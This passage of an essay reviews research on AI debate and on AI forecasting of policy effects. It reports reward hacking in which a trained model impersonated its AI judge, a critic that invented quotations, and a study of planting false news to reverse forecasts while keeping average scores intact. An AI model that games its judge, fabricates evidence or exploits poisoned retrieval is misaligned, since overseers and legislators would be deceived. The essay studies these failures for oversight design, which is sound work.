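*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) appears to be the first paper to train language models with prover-estimator debate. It used Meta's Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. The prover defended an answer to a multiple-choice question about a long text, and larger AI models stood in for the human who judges the final claim. The estimator learned to match its probabilities to those judgments, and the prover learned to earn points.

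Neither the estimator nor the prover improved much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The prover's reward stayed near or below zero, and its behaviour hardly changed from before training.

According to Guan and Hou, the prover's sub-claims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support, so a verdict on the last one gave little information about the original answer. In their account, this made the rewards too noisy for the estimator to learn good probabilities. It often guessed close to 50%, which left the prover with no consistent mistakes to exploit. Honesty is in theory the best strategy in this game, but training doesn't necessarily find it.

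Guan and Hou say their results don't refute the protocol. They also argue that the failure is structural and not merely a matter of scale. This is harder to accept, because a model that can't divide a claim sensibly will fail under any rules. They never planted hidden errors in the arguments, so their experiment didn't test whether prover-estimator debate solves the problem it was designed for.

### What evidence would settle the question

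Measuring ρ for real policy analyses would give the most direct evidence. Researchers could take several dozen analyses that experts consider sound, have AIs divide each one in different ways, and look for the smallest sets of steps whose failure would reverse the recommendation. Gao and Xiao already do something similar for statistical choices, at a cost of tens of dollars a paper. If most sound analyses had a version with three or four levels and a ρ of about 5 at each, between 370 and 1,900 human judgments would be enough to audit one. That is a lot for a citizen but manageable for a budget office. If most were long chains of necessary steps, the lower bound implies that debate would save few of those judgments, at least while human judgment remains a black box.

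An AI that knows the right answer may also be unable to find a stable argument for it. The researcher Jacob Pfau gives the example of a debate over whether a particular textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the book and the judge can't. A dishonest debater can offer a correct proof that differs from the book's, so the honest one has to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear. Pfau doesn't know what independent evidence for that would look like. Policy advice often depends on the same kind of expert taste, for example in deciding which of several defensible models best fits a new benefit.

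A better training test would follow the order Guan and Hou propose. Researchers would first make sure the verdicts on the final claims are reliable, then train the estimator alone until its probabilities are good, and only then let the two AIs compete. After that, they could plant errors that neither AI can find and see whether the prover still benefits from them.

Barnes would like such experiments to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with the arguments, and to test whether debate gives the right answer with very high reliability. Researchers more often test whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. That requires many examples, so each one has to be quick and shallow, and errors are hard to hide in shallow arguments.

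## Whether debate leads real judges to the truth

These tests usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for an assigned answer. That answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believes the adviser does no better than a coin toss. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods using questions about science fiction stories that the judge hadn't read. The debaters and advisers, mostly students from a university debating team, could read the story and quote short passages from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, but debate had no advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers. Akbir Khan and others (2024) later got good results with AI debaters in the same kind of test. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026)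 report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that when Zachary Kenton and others (2024) used tasks with no hidden text, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Much of debate's early success therefore came from getting facts to a judge who couldn't look them up.

An AI report of thousands of pages is a bit like the hidden story in the experiment, because legislators won't read most of it and a debater could quote the page that matters. But the judges in that experiment could understand a quoted passage as well as the debaters could, whereas a legislator might read the page on how the AI estimated employment and still not know whether it was right.

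### Ten discoveries and 507 decisions

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported a test in which the debaters had no hidden text. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments such as nuclear fusion and black hole imaging. One pair is about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement is that the government banned the flights, which held back an existing market. The false one is that it funded research into them and gave up because they weren't viable.

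The researchers recruited participants online and told them not to look anything up. Participants first said what they believed about the general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, and the researchers balanced the groups so that about half held the false belief. Some then picked one of the two specific statements, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Others questioned a single copy of Claude that argued for an assigned statement. The researchers analysed 507 human decisions in all.

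| What people did | Number | Right before | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned one consultant | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 127 people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AIs | 105 people | 50.5% | 57.1% |
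| Majority vote of three debate readers | 72 panels | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| The same vote, weighted by confidence | 72 panels | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant, but it amounts to 15 more right answers among 92 people. The group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, and the final figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so that figure alone is consistent with guessing. The discussion groups provide more evidence, because their members also answered after reading the debate and before talking to anyone. Of all 324 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, 48% were right before and 59% after, with a margin of error of about five points. So people who read a debate probably do better than chance, but not by much.

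The comparison with consultancy is also shaky. The two groups finished nine points apart, but with so few people, a gap of up to 15 points could easily arise by chance. The debate group improved by 19 points more than the consultancy group, but part of that difference may come from the debate group's unusually low start.

For an audit, 57.6% accuracy is very poor. A legislature that put 100 such claims to people like these would get about 42 wrong verdicts. A majority vote of about 115 people would be right 95% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but people who share a false belief tend to make the same mistakes. Among those who started with the false general belief, debate raised accuracy from 20% to 44%, which is still worse than a coin toss.

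Carro and colleagues got their best result, 65.3% correct, by sorting people who had read the same debate into groups of three afterwards and counting confident votes more heavily. The members of these panels never met, and with 72 panels, the margin of error is about 11 points. Actual discussion did not improve accuracy, as people who talked to each other were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Confidence was more useful than discussion for finding correct answers. Among people who read a debate alone or had not yet discussed it, answers given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but these made up only 28% of the answers.

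Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The stronger models already answered most questions correctly without a debate, so they had little room to improve.

Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are hard only because people don't know the facts, and that no subject experts checked the statements. The researchers also assigned the statements that the debaters defended, whereas a dishonest AI could look for the false claims that people find hardest to reject.

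### Claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a policy argument. The study used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles, on questions such as whether homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. The judges were 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o, given sources to cite, played the debaters and the consultant, and the judges could question it over three rounds. A session took about 11 minutes.

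Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the second figure could be due to chance. Debate improved both groups by about seven points, so this gap doesn't show that it mainly helps people who already trust the scientific consensus. The groups differed in their response to consultancy, which lowered the accuracy of mainstream judges from 63% to 56% and raised that of sceptics from 59% to 64%.

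The two camps were about equally accurate both at the start (64% and 62%) and at the end (71% and 69%). The final result is good news for a divided legislature, but the camps' general views had little to do with whether they got these particular claims right, even at the start. In the experiment on scientific discoveries, people with a false general belief started at 20%. A fight over benefits may be closer to that experiment, because someone who thinks benefits make people idle already has an answer to most of the specific questions.

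Judges who were confident in a wrong answer usually kept it. Of those who were at least 70% confident, a third changed their answer after a debate and 42% after a consultancy, a difference that could be chance. Debate did make judges' confidence more realistic than consultancy did, with a Brier score of 0.231 against 0.335 (lower is better). But a judge who always said 50% would score 0.25, which is only slightly worse than the debate judges and much better than the consultancy judges.

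Rahman and colleagues also tested debate on claims about climate change, but only with AI judges. On the COVID-19 claims, AI judges imitating the human participants reached 78.5% accuracy after debates.

### When a critic helps

Consultancy is a weak baseline for debate in these experiments because the consultant has to defend a false answer half the time, whereas an ordinary AI adviser would usually argue for what it thought was true. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) therefore had an AI proposer solve a problem and argue for its own solution. In the debates, a critic also said whether it agreed. The judge, a weaker AI, saw the whole problem and decided whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, so the researchers could check every verdict.

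Each judge received a macro-F1 score out of 100, which averages how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. Adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, mainly because the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two.

Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the successes from the failures. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check what the critic said. In one of the failed pairings, the judge was the small open model gpt-oss-20B. Without a critic, it had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of the cases it judged correctly. With a critic, this fell to 16% to 31%, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said. Busy legislative staff might well also summarise a critic's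 points instead of checking the argument themselves.

Where debate worked, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's. A judge who uses a critic well thus becomes about as good as the critic, which is a large gain if the critic is much better than the judge. But the judge is also limited by what the critic can find. In the child allowance debate, if the challenger can't find the 75 groups of parents who would stop working, it can't help the judge find them.

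A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals added almost nothing. This is consistent with the theory, in which many rounds let the judge narrow a long argument down to one small step, because these solutions were short enough for the judge to check whole. Elasky and colleagues warn that they tested only five pairings and that the size of the gain depends on the prompt. With a simpler prompt, one gain fell from 14 points to 7. They also don't know whether the method works in subjects where no program can check the answer.

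### Training an AI to win

Nobody had trained those critics to win, and such training can lead to judge hacking. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model learns to give answers that an AI judge scores more highly. Researchers call it reward hacking when the model raises its scores by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge scored it. In debate, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge gave the solution a lower score. The judge never saw the correct answers during training, but the researchers used them to measure what the model had learned.

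Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's scores kept rising. The model had learned to write comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so almost every time. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed there. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap. That accuracy didn't decline matters more than the two extra points, because on policy questions nobody could see accuracy falling and stop the training in time.

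Kenton and colleagues also told the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, presumably because solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win. They call this a fairly mild test, since an AI might learn dishonest habits that are more ingrained than an instruction in a prompt.

In early experiments, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favoured long texts. The researchers stopped this by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words. They think AIs trained in debate will learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless the rules restrict them. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic regularly invented quotations, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply to the critic offset much of the damage.

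A word limit can also make some flaws hard to explain. A critic can say "line 12 divides by zero" in five words, but may need several pages to explain why the parents in a study weren't comparable to parents today. Kenton and colleagues expect false but plausible arguments to be harder to spot in subjects without verifiable answers, but they haven't yet tested such subjects.

### A wider gap in ability

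In these experiments the judges were weaker than the debaters, but the debaters were not superhuman. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens as the gap between judge and debater grows. They had language models of different strengths debate and judge questions about common misconceptions. They compared each model's success in each role with its general Elo rating, taken from a website where people vote on which of two AI answers is better.

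Stronger models were better judges but not noticeably better at fooling a judge. If this holds for people, a human judge wouldn't do worse as the debaters improved. But the pattern comes from short factual questions and from models that are now well out of date.

Engels and colleagues used these results to estimate how well a weak model could oversee a much stronger one through a chain of models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one. They estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time if the final model were 400 Elo points stronger than the first judge. In chess, a player with a 400-point advantage expects to score about ten points out of eleven. A judge who guessed would succeed 50% of the time, so debate adds almost nothing at this gap, and the estimate gets even closer to 50% at larger gaps. Since the debaters' strength hardly mattered, the drop presumably comes from the first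 judge's weakness. The researchers extrapolated the figure from fitted lines and didn't run such a chain.

### Whether persuasive skill helps truth and falsehood equally

AI is already better than the best human debaters at changing people's minds in text conversations. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose ten British policy issues, had three weeks' notice, and could win up to £1,000. In chats that typically lasted 14 minutes, they moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while AI moved them by 12.9 points.

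The debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but they still lost to it. They matched it only when the researchers made it write messages as short as a person's, and as slowly. This cut the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion very well across both people and AIs.

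Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People also couldn't tell when they were hearing falsehoods, since their sense that the other side had made things up was almost uncorrelated with the share of inaccurate claims. Most of the persuasive effect was gone five to ten months later, but a legislature may vote within days of reading an AI's advice.

However, nobody argued back in these conversations, so they were more like consultancy than debate. The experiments on scientific discoveries and on COVID-19 claims show the effect of a rival. The table compares how often people corrected an initially wrong answer with how often they gave up an initially right one.

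| Experiment | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers given up |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy, mainstream judges | 42% | 36% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate, mainstream judges | 43% | 13% |

Debate was no better than consultancy at correcting wrong answers, but far fewer judges gave up right ones. Debate judges weren't switching at random, because then the two columns would be about equal.

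Judges were somewhat easier to persuade of the truth than of a falsehood, even when they heard only one side. In the COVID-19 experiment, a lone consultant arguing for the truth persuaded 75% of the judges who had started out wrong, while one arguing for a falsehood persuaded 51% of those who had started out right.

These figures don't show what happens as both debaters become more persuasive. If extra skill helps both sides equally, the judge is no better off. Debate improves with skill only if a skilled AI can find more to say against a false claim than against a true one. Michael and colleagues found signs of this. With skilled humans in place of GPT-4, debate was more accurate and consultancy was less accurate. In 46% of the mistakes that judges made in human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a better debater might have found. In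 52% of the mistakes in human consultancies, the consultant had kept the relevant evidence from the judge, and a better consultant would presumably do this more often.

Their judges, though, had software that highlighted genuine quotations from the story, so a debater couldn't pass off an invented one. The critic in the mathematics experiment exploited the lack of such a check when it made up quotations. A legislature could easily require one for quotations from studies and figures from official tables, but not for a claim about how many parents would work if the allowance didn't exist.

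### An experiment on policy effects

None of these experiments asked a judge to predict what a policy would do, or used debaters that were both far more capable than the judge and trained to deceive people. The arguments were also short enough to read in minutes. A legislature that relied on debate to assess the child allowance would differ from these experiments in all three ways.

Scoring judges' verdicts requires knowing the right answers, but nobody can observe how a country would have fared without a policy it adopted. Researchers could start with a simulated country of, say, ten million households and learn an allowance's true effect there by running the simulation thousands of times with the allowance and without it. The debaters could run the simulation as often as they liked, while the judges would get a 20-page description and could look up a few dozen households. This would create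 a much larger gap in knowledge between debaters and judges than hiding a short story from the judges does.

The judges should be people who do this kind of work, such as budget office staff, and they should have a full day for each case. Some would work alone, some with one AI that chose its own answer, some with one AI defending an assigned answer, and some with two AIs in debate. The researchers would first train the AIs to win against practice judges, because an AI that has only been told to mislead may not do it well. In some cases, the researchers would show the AIs the total effect on employment but not which groups of parents it came from, so that a dishonest AI could use an obfuscated argument.

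Researchers should count false claims accepted and true claims rejected separately, since a single accuracy figure mixes up soundness and completeness. Judges would have to reject 59 false claims in a row, or 92 of 93, to show with 95% confidence that they accept less than 5% of false claims. Testing 59 false claims and 59 true ones would take about 120 days of staff time for each method. Showing only that debate beats consultancy, with judges right 80% of the time rather than 70%, would take about 290 cases for each method, and a legislature using debate would still be wrong one time in five.

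The choice of false claims matters as much as the number. A separate team should test many false claims on practice judges and keep the ones that fool the most, because a dishonest AI would do the same. The researchers could then repeat the experiment with stronger debaters while keeping the judges' ability the same. If the judges accepted more false claims as the debaters got stronger, the flat line that Engels and colleagues found for debaters wouldn't hold for people.

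Real parents may not behave like simulated ones, so a second stage should use unpublished results from randomised trials of actual benefits. The debaters would argue about what a trial had found, and the judges would decide before the results came out. The researchers would also have to check that the AIs could predict the results better than the staff could, since otherwise the AIs would have no extra knowledge to give the judges. Few large trials of this kind finish each year, so this stage would take much longer than the first.

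## Whether success on resolved forecasts carries over to policy effects

Ordinary forecasting questions resolve every day, unlike large trials of benefits. ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasting, has more than 400,000 scored forecasts on prediction-market questions alone. A legislature that wanted to judge an AI adviser by its record would probably start with results like these.

### AI systems against superforecasters

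The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench and uses it to compare AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and similar platforms.

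In October 2025 the superforecasters still had a clear lead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave them a Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best AI model it tested. By July 2026, when the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the lead had almost gone. The top AI system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several language models. If it were as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap like the observed one about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. These tests can miss a real difference, so they don't prove that the AIs are equally good. The institute notes that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, which fits parity better than an AI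 lead.

The humans and the AIs also answered different questions. Thirty-nine superforecasters made forecasts once, in July 2024, and FRI adjusts scores for the difficulty of each question. On market questions, it does so by subtracting the market's squared error. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's data, reports that on the 57 resolved market questions from 2024, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100. The superforecasters therefore beat the market by 0.017, while Cassi's system beat it by 0.022 on later questions.

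FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026 but had published no results from it by early December. The best recent evidence comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs contests between professional forecasters and AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the professionals still ranked above every bot. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so a legislature would have to choose its AI carefully.

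### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome, published *Not So Fast* eight days after FRI's announcement. Some of its objections are sound. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers, but the 2024 group worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment also objects that many market questions are nothing like the ones governments ask. One market question was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can largely answer from climate data.

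FRI had already listed the age of the human forecasts among its caveats. The Metaculus results partly address the objection, because the professionals there competed in 2026. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus as evidence that professionals were winning by a large margin, but that is no longer true.

Good Judgment has since compared its superforecasters with a prediction market instead of with AI. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that they scored 0.086 on 16 races, against Polymarket's 0.101 (lower is better). Those figures assumed a Democratic win in Alaska, where the count was unfinished, but the superforecasters would have been ahead either way. Sixteen races that share a national swing are far too few to establish a gap of that size.

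### How much of the score comes from the market price

Forecasters on ForecastBench usually see the market price for each market question as it stood ten days before their forecast was due. Good Judgment cites an earlier FRI finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with these prices, which suggests that GPT-4.5 mostly repeated the price with small changes. Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and its written reasoning relied heavily on market trackers.

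A high correlation could also arise if the AI and the market independently reached the same answers. FRI's baseline models provide better evidence because they answered the same questions with and without the market price. Dominus compares their results with other scores on the Brier Index, a version of the Brier score on which higher is better.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
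| Anyone who always says 50% | 50 |
| Baseline AI models without the price | 51.5 |
| Baseline AI models with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models did little better than someone who knew nothing when they weren't given the market price, and they did worse than if they had copied the price when they were given it. They lack the search tools of the best systems, so these results don't show how Cassi's system would do without a price. But Cassi's system uses prices too. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that an earlier version rechecked any forecast that differed greatly from the market price, which improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01.

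The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and some of their written explanations refer to them. Copying is therefore not limited to AI, and it is fairer to ask who improves on the price. Dominus tested 527 entries in August 2026. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Without that correction, about 90 entries weren't clearly worse, and two of them, Cassi's system and the superforecasters, were significantly better. Chance alone would produce about two such results even if none of the 90 had a real advantage.

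Dominus argues that it is fair to test those two without the correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. On that basis, both probably beat the market. The comparison also puts forecasters at a disadvantage, because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which is more accurate than the older price they saw. Some of the 442 may have improved on that older price, but three quarters of the entries on the public leaderboard did no better than copying it.

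Other evidence is mixed. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, found that the models' contribution stayed near zero over 25 rounds and didn't grow with model size. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes meeting a founder whose AI had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Such profits would be direct evidence of beating the market price, but founders whose AIs lost money have less reason to talk about it.

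No market quotes a price for the child allowance's effect on employment, so an AI whose record depends on improving slightly on other people's estimates would have to make this forecast without them. An agency that uses a record to choose an adviser should therefore ask for forecasts made without access to market prices and report how much they improve on a simple baseline.

### One false news article

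The best forecasting systems also depend on the news they find. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested what happens when some of that news is false. For each of 308 resolved questions about sports, politics and economic releases, they had an AI write one false news report describing an invented event that favoured one answer. The report could quote invented sources, but it couldn't state the outcome or give the forecasting system instructions.

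Zhang and Stadie placed a false report above four genuine news passages and had four AI models forecast again. Of the forecasts that had disagreed with the report, 74.0% switched to the answer it supported. The rate was 87.8% for politics, 82.6% for economic releases and 51.1% for sports. Only about 5% switched when the models hadn't read the false report. Across all cases, the false report changed the favoured answer 52% of the time, while a genuine article in the same position changed it 17% of the time, so the models weren't simply reacting to new information.

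An attacker also needs the AI to find the false report. On political questions, a simple system that searched once found it in 33% of runs. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading forecasting systems that search many times, and these found it in 97% or 98% of runs. One of them then reversed 63% of its opposing forecasts and the other 74%. Thorough searching helps these systems make accurate forecasts but exposes them to more false reports. However, they searched an archive of only a few thousand passages, and on the open web a false report would compete with many more passages.

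The models couldn't reliably identify the false reports either. When Zhang and Stadie showed them single passages from a similar test on share prices, the models flagged 98% of the false passages as fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine ones. A filter based on these judgments stopped most of the reversals but removed about a third of the genuine news. It also caught only 35% of real articles in which the attacker had changed a single fact.

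An agency that tracked only average accuracy would miss the attack's effect. On the share price questions, the models predicted the direction correctly 48% of the time before the attack and 52% after it. When the false report pointed the right way, their accuracy rose from 46% to 86%, and when it pointed the wrong way, it fell from 50% to 15%. These changes nearly cancelled out because the attackers were guessing which way the price would move.

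A lobby group that wanted to defeat the child allowance could plant false news to corrupt just the AI's forecast about that bill. Corrupting one forecast in a thousand would change the AI's average Brier score by at most 0.001, so the agency would still see an excellent record. A good record is evidence about forecasts made under similar conditions, and most of a record consists of routine questions that few people have a reason to plant false news about. An agency could test for this weakness by planting false reports in a private copy of the news archive and measuring how far the AI's forecasts move.

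### The same correct forecast, two different effects

Even if nobody interferes, both AIs in the child allowance debate could correctly forecast how many parents will have jobs but disagree about how many would have had jobs without the allowance. At least one of them would then be wrong about the allowance's effect despite having a perfect forecasting record.

An AI can also forecast accurately without any view about a policy's effects. If a region's poverty rate rarely moves by more than a point in a year, a forecaster who repeats last year's figure will nearly always be close. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company and thinks AI is now close to the best human forecasters, makes the related point that someone making a decision can't do much with the probability of a single outcome, and also needs to know what would make it more or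 less likely.

Predicting what will happen to individual families is harder still. In 2020 Matthew Salganik and colleagues published the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families when a child was 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether a parent had lost a job. The teams had nearly 13,000 variables on about 4,200 families, collected from the child's birth to age nine. The best entries explained about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

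A legislature shouldn't expect an AI to predict which families will struggle under the allowance, at least not from data like these. Today's AI might do better than the methods of 2020, but the challenge suggests that more data and better models may not help much. It is weaker evidence about how well an AI can predict totals. If each of a million parents independently has a 1% chance of leaving work, nobody can predict which parents will leave, but the number will almost certainly be between 9,700 and 10,300. To predict a policy's effect, the AI has to estimate how the allowance changes that 1% chance.

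### Predicting the results of experiments

Randomised experiments measure effects, so researchers can use them to score an AI on effects as well as events.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (a later version appeared in *Nature* in 2026), collected 70 survey experiments with 476 measured effects. They had GPT-4 answer each survey as a range of simulated Americans would, then compared the simulated groups to predict the effects. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, at least as good as human forecasters' predictions. But a high correlation shows only that an AI can tell which effects are larger, since an AI that predicted every effect to be twice its real size would still have a correlation of 1.

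These experiments also measured survey answers, and a parent who says in a survey that they would keep working may still leave their job. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used an experiment on climate messages with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three small AI models imitated individual participants about as accurately as simple statistical models trained on real answers. But in estimating the messages' effects, the AI models' errors were about twice as large, at roughly 9 points on a 100-point scale.

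The errors were largest for people's actions, as opposed to their beliefs. In the real data, belief in climate change was only weakly related to action, with a correlation of 0.11. In one model's simulated data the correlation was 0.39, so the simulated people's actions matched their beliefs more closely than real people's did. Showing the models examples of similar people's answers made the imitations more realistic but usually made the predicted effects less accurate. A legislature shouldn't trust an AI's estimate of an allowance's effect just because its simulated parents sound like real ones. However, the models in this study were old and small, and newer ones do much better on a harder task.

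In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave AI models the registered plans for economic studies, nearly all of them randomised, and compared their forecasts with results that came out after the models' training data ended. The models had no internet access, so planted articles could not mislead them. The main sample has 1,459 effects from 36 papers.

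The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, a unit that allows comparison across outcomes such as incomes and test scores. Predicting the average effect found in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. The models also estimated their uncertainty well. For five of the six, the true result fell inside their 80% ranges between 75% and 83% of the time.

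This is the best evidence so far that an AI's forecasting skill extends to the effects of policies, but the forecasts are not precise enough to settle the dispute over the child allowance. If 80% of parents work, the standard deviation of employment is 40 percentage points, so an error of 0.053 standard deviations is about 2.1 points, while the proposer and the challenger disagree by only 0.6 points. Errors for employment may be smaller than for other outcomes, and part of the measured error comes from chance variation in the studies. But an AI with this record could more easily rule out a very large fall in employment than choose between falls of 0.5% and 1.25%.

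Vivalt compared the models with simple benchmarks, not with economists. The studies had unusually detailed plans, and those with longer plans tended to be easier to forecast. A few papers accounted for much of the error, so the 862 effects are much less evidence than 862 independent effects would be. One sample question was how a pricing scheme would change the share of a shop's visitors who bought something, which is very different from forecasting the effects of a permanent benefit for 70 million children. The review *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) notes that AI predictions of economic field experiments have had blind spots where gender, ethnicity or social norms matter. Mothers' employment involves at least two of these.

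A persuasive explanation can't make up for a missing track record. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) asked 25 AI models and 73 scholars to predict which features of academic papers are associated with discussions of inequality, and to explain why. Independent raters preferred the AIs' theories, which were more elaborate, but the extra complexity didn't make the predictions more accurate. Individual AIs mostly did as well as individual scholars or better, but when the researchers pooled each group's predictions, the scholars did better on one of the four tasks and there was no clear difference on the others.

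### A sealed test on randomised trials

A stronger test would cover many more trials, include human rivals, and check whether accuracy declines as the trials come to resemble national policies. It could work like this:

1. Research funders give a public registry the full plan of every trial they support before anyone knows the results.
2. Each AI company names one fixed version of its model, which forecasts every effect and gives a range for each. Teams of economists, teams of superforecasters and a budget office's own staff do the same.
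3. The registry locks the forecasts away and publishes a short cryptographic code for each file, so that nobody can change a forecast later.
4. When a trial reports its results, the registry opens and scores all the forecasts for it.

Sealing the forecasts prevents them from influencing the people who run the trial or take part in it. All of them should be opened, because a company that submitted a hundred versions of its model and revealed only the best would seem far more skilled than it was. Comparing each forecaster with rivals makes it hard for an ignorant one to pass. The rivals should include two simple forecasters, one that always predicts no effect and one that always predicts the average effect of earlier trials.

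The test could take years. Suppose one forecaster's squared error is lower than another's by 0.005 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03 in the difference across trials. By the same arithmetic as for Brier scores, the registry would need about 280 trials to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Vivalt found 36 usable papers from most of a year, and at that rate collecting enough trials would take about seven years. Funders could speed this up by requiring detailed plans, and larger gaps would take fewer trials to detect. In Vivalt's sample, after an adjustment for chance variation in the studies, GPT-6 Astra's squared error was 55% lower than the error from using the average effect in the other papers as the forecast.

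That percentage would help measure whether skill carries over to harder cases. Before the registry opened any forecasts, people who hadn't seen them would record how many people each trial covered, how long it followed them, and how many earlier trials had tested something similar. The registry could then compare the percentage for trials that paid a few hundred families with the percentage for trials that paid everyone in a town, where wages and rents might also change. It could also compare forecasts of effects after one year with forecasts of effects after five years in the same trial. If the AI's advantage fell from 55% to 20% for whole towns and disappeared for treatments without precedent, a legislature would have little reason to prefer the AI's forecast for a new national benefit to an average of past results.

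Some trials should compare two policies directly, such as an allowance and a tax credit of equal cost, because a legislature chooses between options. An AI could misjudge the size of both effects and still pick the better policy every time. The registry could also run each AI twice, once with only the trial's plan and once with a news archive containing some false reports. The difference would show how much the AI gains from searching and how easily someone could mislead it.

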